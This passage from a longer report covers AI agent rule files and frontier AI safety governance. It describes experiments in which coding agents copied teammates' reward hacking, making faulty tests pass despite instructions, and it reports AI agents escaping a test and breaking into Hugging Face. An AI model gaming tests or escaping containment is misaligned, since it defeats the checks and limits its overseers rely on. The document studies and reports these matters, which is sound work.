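The AGENTS.md convention spread within months, while programmers still disagreed about review, probably because a common file name saves work for everyone who uses it and requires nobody to give anything up. The standard sets only the file's name. Salerno and colleagues cite early research by Treude and colleagues in which developers used such files to set requirements on privacy, fairness and accountability. They also cite a study of "skills", which are reusable instructions for agents. People often copied these from each other and adapted the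 practical steps, but left the limits on behaviour largely unchanged.

A rule in such a file, like one telling an agent to stay out of a folder, works only if the model complies. Access controls can keep the agent out even if the model ignores the rule.

### Agents that copy a teammate's cheating

Agents may be less likely to follow a rule when they can see that another agent has broken it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, treating each working session as one agent. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to suit particular tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test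 pass.

Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. Others worked in teams and could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which usually marked code as accepted if it had passed the visible tests. In most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. These are some of the results for the main model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna:

| What agents saw in the shared file or team chat | Share that cheated |
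|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, marked as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat with no label, and no warning | 76% |
| A cheat with no label, and one warning from an honest agent | 15% |
| A cheat with no label, and two warnings | 3% |

The rows come from several experiments, so small differences between them mean little. A warning worked much less well after the cheat had been accepted, and 82% of agents cheated despite it. Even when an AI reviewer in one experiment rejected all but one of 172 cheats, 34% of the agents that then saw the cheats also cheated.

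Vaid offers two explanations. Agents may treat an "accepted" label as permission, which would explain why they copied the same code less often when it had a different label. The cheat also shows them how to pass a test that no honest program can pass, which would explain why they copied even rejected code. Both are probably true. Even without a planted example, 33% of agents in new teams with an empty file cheated in the first round. Vaid traced this to one sentence telling them that code would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests.

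The effect had limits. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat often cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% of those that had not). When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but none cheated on a second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated in these tests, and reported the faulty test all 84 times it saw an accepted cheat. About four fifths of the agents were copies of a single model, so the results are detailed evidence about a few models but weak evidence about AI agents in general.

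Vaid compares the findings with older research in which people broke rules more readily after seeing signs that others had. But the new experiments tested only AI agents, which had no pay, reputation or friendships at stake. Language models also tend to continue whatever pattern is in front of them, which could produce the same result even if the agents had nothing like the expectations Bicchieri describes about what others do and approve of. To learn whether programmers behave this way, researchers would have to show some teams that colleagues' unread code was going through without complaint, and see whether those teams reviewed less than others.

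The experiments are more directly relevant to the people who supervise agents. If a programmer accepts a bad change without reading it, the harm may stop there when one agent works alone, but when agents read each other's accepted work, the others could copy the change. Vaid's labels mostly came from an automated test and never from a person, so nobody has yet shown that careless human approval has this effect.

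## AI developers' own safety practices and the laws that adopted them, 2023 to 2026

Since 2023, most leading developers of frontier AI models, the most capable ones, have published a safety framework. Each framework sets out which dangerous capabilities the company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. No law required the first frameworks, but California now requires such frameworks, and New York and Illinois will from January 2027.

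### If-then promises

Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on September 19, 2023. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and was then part of a group called ARC, had been promoting the idea. Anthropic (2026) describes the policy as a set of conditional promises in its announcement of the third version. For example, if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the company would have to strengthen its protections against misuse and theft of the model.

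Anthropic grouped these protections into AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away.

The company hoped its staff would treat the safeguards as a condition of launching a model. It also hoped that competitors would publish similar policies and that legislators would eventually draw on them. OpenAI published a framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

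The first hope was at least partly fulfilled. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its level 3 safeguards, including software that screens questions and answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to build better screening. That is the company's own account, but the safeguards exist, and some competitors have added similar ones.

### From a company's policy to a statute

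Governments took up the framework in five steps:

| Text | What it added | What it left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A public promise by 16 companies to publish frameworks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below their thresholds | The thresholds, the tests and whether to keep the promise |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | Detailed steps for assessing risks, reports to a regulator, and outside evaluation in most cases | How much risk to accept, and whether to sign |
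| California's SB 53, in force January 2026 | A legal duty to publish a framework and comply with it, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | The thresholds and safeguards |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours, where California allows 15 days | Much the same as in California |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | An independent audit every year, starting in 2028 | Writing the framework |

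The Seoul commitments, which companies made at a summit in South Korea, had no penalties. The twenty companies that eventually signed agreed to publish a framework by February 2025, but only about a dozen had done so by the end of that year.

Independent experts wrote the European code with comments from about a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act already requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Following the code is the simplest way to show that they have done so. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

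SB 53 made the companies' own safety promises enforceable. California can fine a developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue up to $1 million per violation if it departs from its published framework or misleads the public about following it. But the developer can change the framework, as long as it publishes any significant change and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic endorsed the bill, which largely required what the company already did.

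New York nearly went further. The bill its legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, which would have let the state overrule a developer's judgement about its own model. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign the bill only with amendments that removed this ban and brought the text close to California's. As The Paypers describes it in *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the amended law mainly requires developers to publish and report, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation.

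Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, but will find it much harder to judge whether those were the right tests, because the field has no agreed standard to compare them with.

### Promises that became weaker

Anthropic's original policy required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures could not keep up, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes the earlier policy as a commitment to pause.

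On May 14, 2025, eight days before it released its first model with level 3 protections, Anthropic narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some sophisticated insiders. On February 24, 2026, it dropped the general promise to pause. The company attributed this to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. Time magazine reported that Anthropic kept a narrower promise to delay development if its leaders thought both that it was ahead of its competitors and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

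Anthropic has replaced firm requirements with a published list of safety goals, and it grades its own progress towards them. It also promises to report on its models' risks every three to six months, with outside review in some circumstances.

Anthropic gave two further reasons for the change. The first was that one company might be unable to provide some of the protections that the higher levels called for. It cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". The second was that the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not prove that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

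The ambiguity is a real problem, and a legislature that wrote the same thresholds into a statute would have faced it too. It is a reason to write better tests or take precautions in doubtful cases, as Anthropic says it did, but it doesn't justify letting a company continue when it knows a threshold has been passed.

Holden Karnofsky, who had pushed for the change for about a year and led the rewrite, defended it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that the policy had always allowed revision and had specifically mentioned the possibility that competitors would not make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. In the post's discussion on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, a commenter replied that the policy could have said directly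 that Anthropic's promise depended on what other companies did, and that Anthropic's employees had never described it that way in conversation.

The commenter has the stronger argument. A promise to pause matters mainly when pausing would make a company lose its lead. If competition is a good enough reason to drop the promise, outsiders can't rely on it in the situation Anthropic wrote it for. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that some critics go further and now consider the companies' safety commitments worthless. That is too strong, because Anthropic kept improving its level 3 safeguards and now publishes more about its risks than before.

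OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025. Its revised framework allowed it to relax its requirements if another developer released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI also stopped treating persuasion as a category of risk that it had to track. In September 2025, by contrast, Google DeepMind added a threshold for models that could manipulate people on a large scale.

SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from dropping its promise less than eight weeks after the law took effect. Anthropic meets its legal duties partly through a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Because the law penalises broken promises and sets few minimum requirements, developers have an incentive to put modest promises in the document the state can enforce and ambitious ones elsewhere. Nothing shows that Anthropic chose its wording for this reason.

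### Letting outsiders in

People outside an AI company need to be able to check what it reports about its models. METR had done some of this work before the autumn of 2026. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models posed little catastrophic risk from automating AI research. METR says it saw five passages that the public could not see and received answers to more than two dozen questions for the review. It also describes a separate exercise in which one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

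Outside evaluation became a public issue after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let two safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate for six days. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that critics thought METR had too little time and access. Senator Blumenthal (2026) also wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, about reports that the company had restricted independent auditing.

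In September, Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators access similar to employees', and Altman promised the same. Anthropic gave six METR staff this access in October. It said in *An update on independent evaluators* that it could not veto the evaluators' reports but could require narrow redactions.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* shows the value and the limits of this arrangement. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, and concluded that the risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because it might help competitors to speed up, so readers have to trust METR's judgement of that evidence.

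OpenAI announced its programme on November 16. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations:

| Evaluator | Task | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to escape control, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of one kind, and the systems that monitor models | METR sets its priorities within the agreed scope |
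| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and cheating | Six weeks without payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside a model during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

The terms limit what the evaluators can tell the public. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

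Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes similar limits with unusual candor. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides each request for more access. Transluce will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish results about such models. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That helps if the committee acts on them, but the public will learn least about unreleased models, which may be a company's most capable.

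Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. Only two seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI answered that no standards yet existed for such evaluations and that it expected to deepen the evaluations. It also said evaluators could ask to speak to employees who were not on an approved list. Transluce wrote that its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

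Mowshowitz's mixed verdict seems right. OpenAI chose credible evaluators when no law forced it to, but gave them much less than Altman had promised. A company has good reasons to keep some secrets, such as the details of a security flaw. The difficulty is that the company decides which secrets are justified. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had described its approach in September. Developers could request redactions and would get time to fix problems before evaluators published them.

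### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Outside evaluators also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 1, 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. A week later the researchers published a letter to the company's safety committees, and OpenAI replied the next day.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that three safety researchers it fired had violated "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company denied that the dismissals were about safety concerns or speaking out. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), citing TechCrunch, reports that a spokesperson described a "pattern of misconduct" that went beyond sharing information with an outside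 evaluator. OpenAI did not directly answer questions about which policies the researchers had broken.

The researchers gave different accounts of their cases:

- Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He said the company told him that the problem was the way he had communicated with METR. Talking to METR, he replied, was his job.
- Wang was told that the reason was access to an executive's email. According to Wang, OpenAI had granted that access for recruiting and had not acted on a request to remove it. Wang said that after opening a sensitive message by mistake, it took only minutes to tell the executive.
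- Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor. The letter said he had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety before its near-term interests.

All three denied leaking information to the press. No outside body has published a review of the evidence, and both sides could be partly right. A company can't let every employee decide which confidential material to share, and Nolan cites a Bloomberg report that some of the information concerned the architecture of OpenAI's infrastructure. But OpenAI has not said what the three shared or which rule forbade it, so their former colleagues can't easily tell what is safe to do.

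The letter describes company policies on the investigation as "being developed in real time", and Korbak believed he was following OpenAI's policies and norms. If that is accurate, the researchers relied on a custom of speaking openly with evaluators, and their employer overrode it before staff knew what the limits were. Three employees had no way to make the company negotiate, unlike Stack Overflow's moderators in 2023.

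The law probably did not protect them either. In a post that Nolan quotes, Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, said that Californian law protects employees who report to the government or within their company, but not those who report to private groups or the press. SB 53's protections for safety staff are limited in the same way. Bullock thought this limit was probably right, but withheld judgement on the dismissals. A general right to give secrets to any private group would be easy to abuse. A law could instead protect honest communication with evaluators the company has let in.

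The researchers warned that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak. This is plausible but hard to measure, because people with that fear rarely report it.

### Whether a code of ethics changes decisions

If companies can override their employees' judgement, it matters how much employees would resist on principle. The best-known experiment with programmers is discouraging, because it found no difference between the decisions of participants told to consider a professional code of ethics and those of a control group. *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, 2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large professional body, on 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers. Participants responded to eleven short scenarios, each of which posed an ethical problem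 at work.

The scenarios were imaginary, and people who read a code once for a study may take it less seriously than those who have trained under it for years. The result also concerns general advice, whereas a safety framework can require a specific test before launch and name who must approve it.

In a larger project, Verschuere and colleagues (2018) combined results from 25 laboratories that had repeated an experiment on cheating. They also found that a moral reminder had little effect, since participants who recalled the Ten Commandments beforehand were no more honest than those who recalled books they had read. Nobody seems to have repeated McNamara's experiment with people who build frontier models. Until someone does, there is little basis for expecting a code alone to make them refuse an employer's order.

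### What developers know, and what they stand to lose

Three arguments for relying on the people who build AI are that they know the work best, can act early, and can change a rule quickly when it fails.

The record most clearly supports the second argument. Anthropic published its policy more than two years before SB 53 took effect, and legislators could copy practices that companies had already tried. Expertise is also an advantage, since outsiders could hardly have designed Anthropic's screening software. But Anthropic's own experts could not tell whether its models had crossed the company's biological thresholds. Quick revision can strengthen or weaken a policy. Anthropic published at least five versions of its policy between September 2023 and February 2026, and in those revisions it both improved its reporting and dropped its promise to pause.

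The main objection is that competition puts companies that restrain themselves at a disadvantage. Anthropic and OpenAI have both confirmed this in writing by naming competitors as a reason to relax their rules. Some employees had warned about it earlier, in a June 2024 open letter from more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) quotes their statement that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". Daring Fireball's *Open Letter From AI Researchers* (2024) reproduces a passage in which they added that the companies could not all be relied upon to share information about risks voluntarily. Employees' norms therefore sometimes differ from their employers'.

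Competition can raise standards. Altman promised access for evaluators in response to Anthropic's pledge, and several companies copied the first safety framework. But announcing the same commitments as a rival is much easier than showing the same restraint, and OpenAI's programme fell short of what Altman had announced.

Most of the harm from a disaster would also fall on people outside the company. Suppose a delay would cost a developer $10 billion and lower the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one percentage point. The expected benefit to the world is $100 billion, ten times the cost. But a company worth $500 billion can lose only about that much, so its own expected benefit is $5 billion, and it does better financially by not delaying. These numbers are invented, but the gap between the company's benefit and the world's exists whenever a disaster could cost far more than the company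 is worth. Founders and employees may care about more than money, which narrows the gap but doesn't close it.

Rare disasters also provide little feedback on safety policies. If one policy leaves a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and another leaves 0.2%, the chance of going ten years without a catastrophe is 82% under the first and 98% under the second. After ten such years, nobody could be confident whether they had the safer policy. By contrast, if a lawyer doesn't check citations, opposing counsel may point out an error within two weeks.

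This objection is weaker for dangers that produce smaller accidents first. The Hugging Face attack led to an outside investigation and then to pledges of wider access, so the industry learned something from it. But near misses can make people complacent, as damaged O-rings did at NASA. Some catastrophes, such as an engineered pandemic, might come without a useful warning.

The biologists' agreement at Asilomar is the most hopeful precedent, but their main funder could enforce it. AI developers are companies with many investors, and each company fears that a competitor will get ahead.

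### Who should write the rules, and who should enforce them

Some people still prefer voluntary standards. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, defended them in *Flexible, Pro-Innovation Governance Strategies for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He argued that professional codes, technical standards and industry best practices adapt faster than statutes, and that courts and existing laws can deal with harms that occur. This approach works reasonably well for visible, limited harms, such as a faulty product that injures a customer, but poorly for a disaster so large that no company could pay for the damage.

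Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley drew the opposite conclusion from their time on OpenAI's board, which they left after it tried to remove Altman in 2023. In The Economist in May 2024, they argued that self-governance could not reliably withstand the pressure of profit, and that governments had to build effective regulation. Unusually, OpenAI's non-profit board controlled the business and had a duty to humanity. If that board could not make a dismissal last a week, an ordinary company's promise to restrain itself deserves less trust. One episode with several disputed causes can't prove the general claim, but companies' later retreats from written commitments fit it well.

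Some proposals would let practitioners develop standards and have the law enforce them. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, called industry self-regulation an important first step, but argued that governments would have to help create standards and make sure companies complied. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed a market for regulation. A government would set the required outcome, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of these regulators, which could compete to find better methods. This might keep the rules more current than a statute.

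Developers might hire the most lenient regulator, much as banks before 2008 favoured credit-rating agencies that gave them good ratings. The government would have to check the regulators' results and withdraw licences from those that failed. It would therefore need some of the expertise the scheme was meant to supply.

California, New York and Illinois have adopted a weaker version of this mixture, in which each developer largely writes its own standard. Lawyers' self-regulation is stricter in this respect, because a law firm cannot lower its duty of candour to match a competitor's.

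A common minimum standard for AI developers would remove part of the competitive pressure, since complying would not put a company behind its domestic rivals. Foreign competitors would still be beyond a state's reach. Legislators could base the first requirements on what several developers already do, such as testing whether their models help with biological weapons, and let outside evaluators publish whether each company met them. The ambiguous results of the biology tests are a reason not to set exact thresholds in a statute, but a law can require a precaution when tests are inconclusive and stop a company from dropping it on its own.
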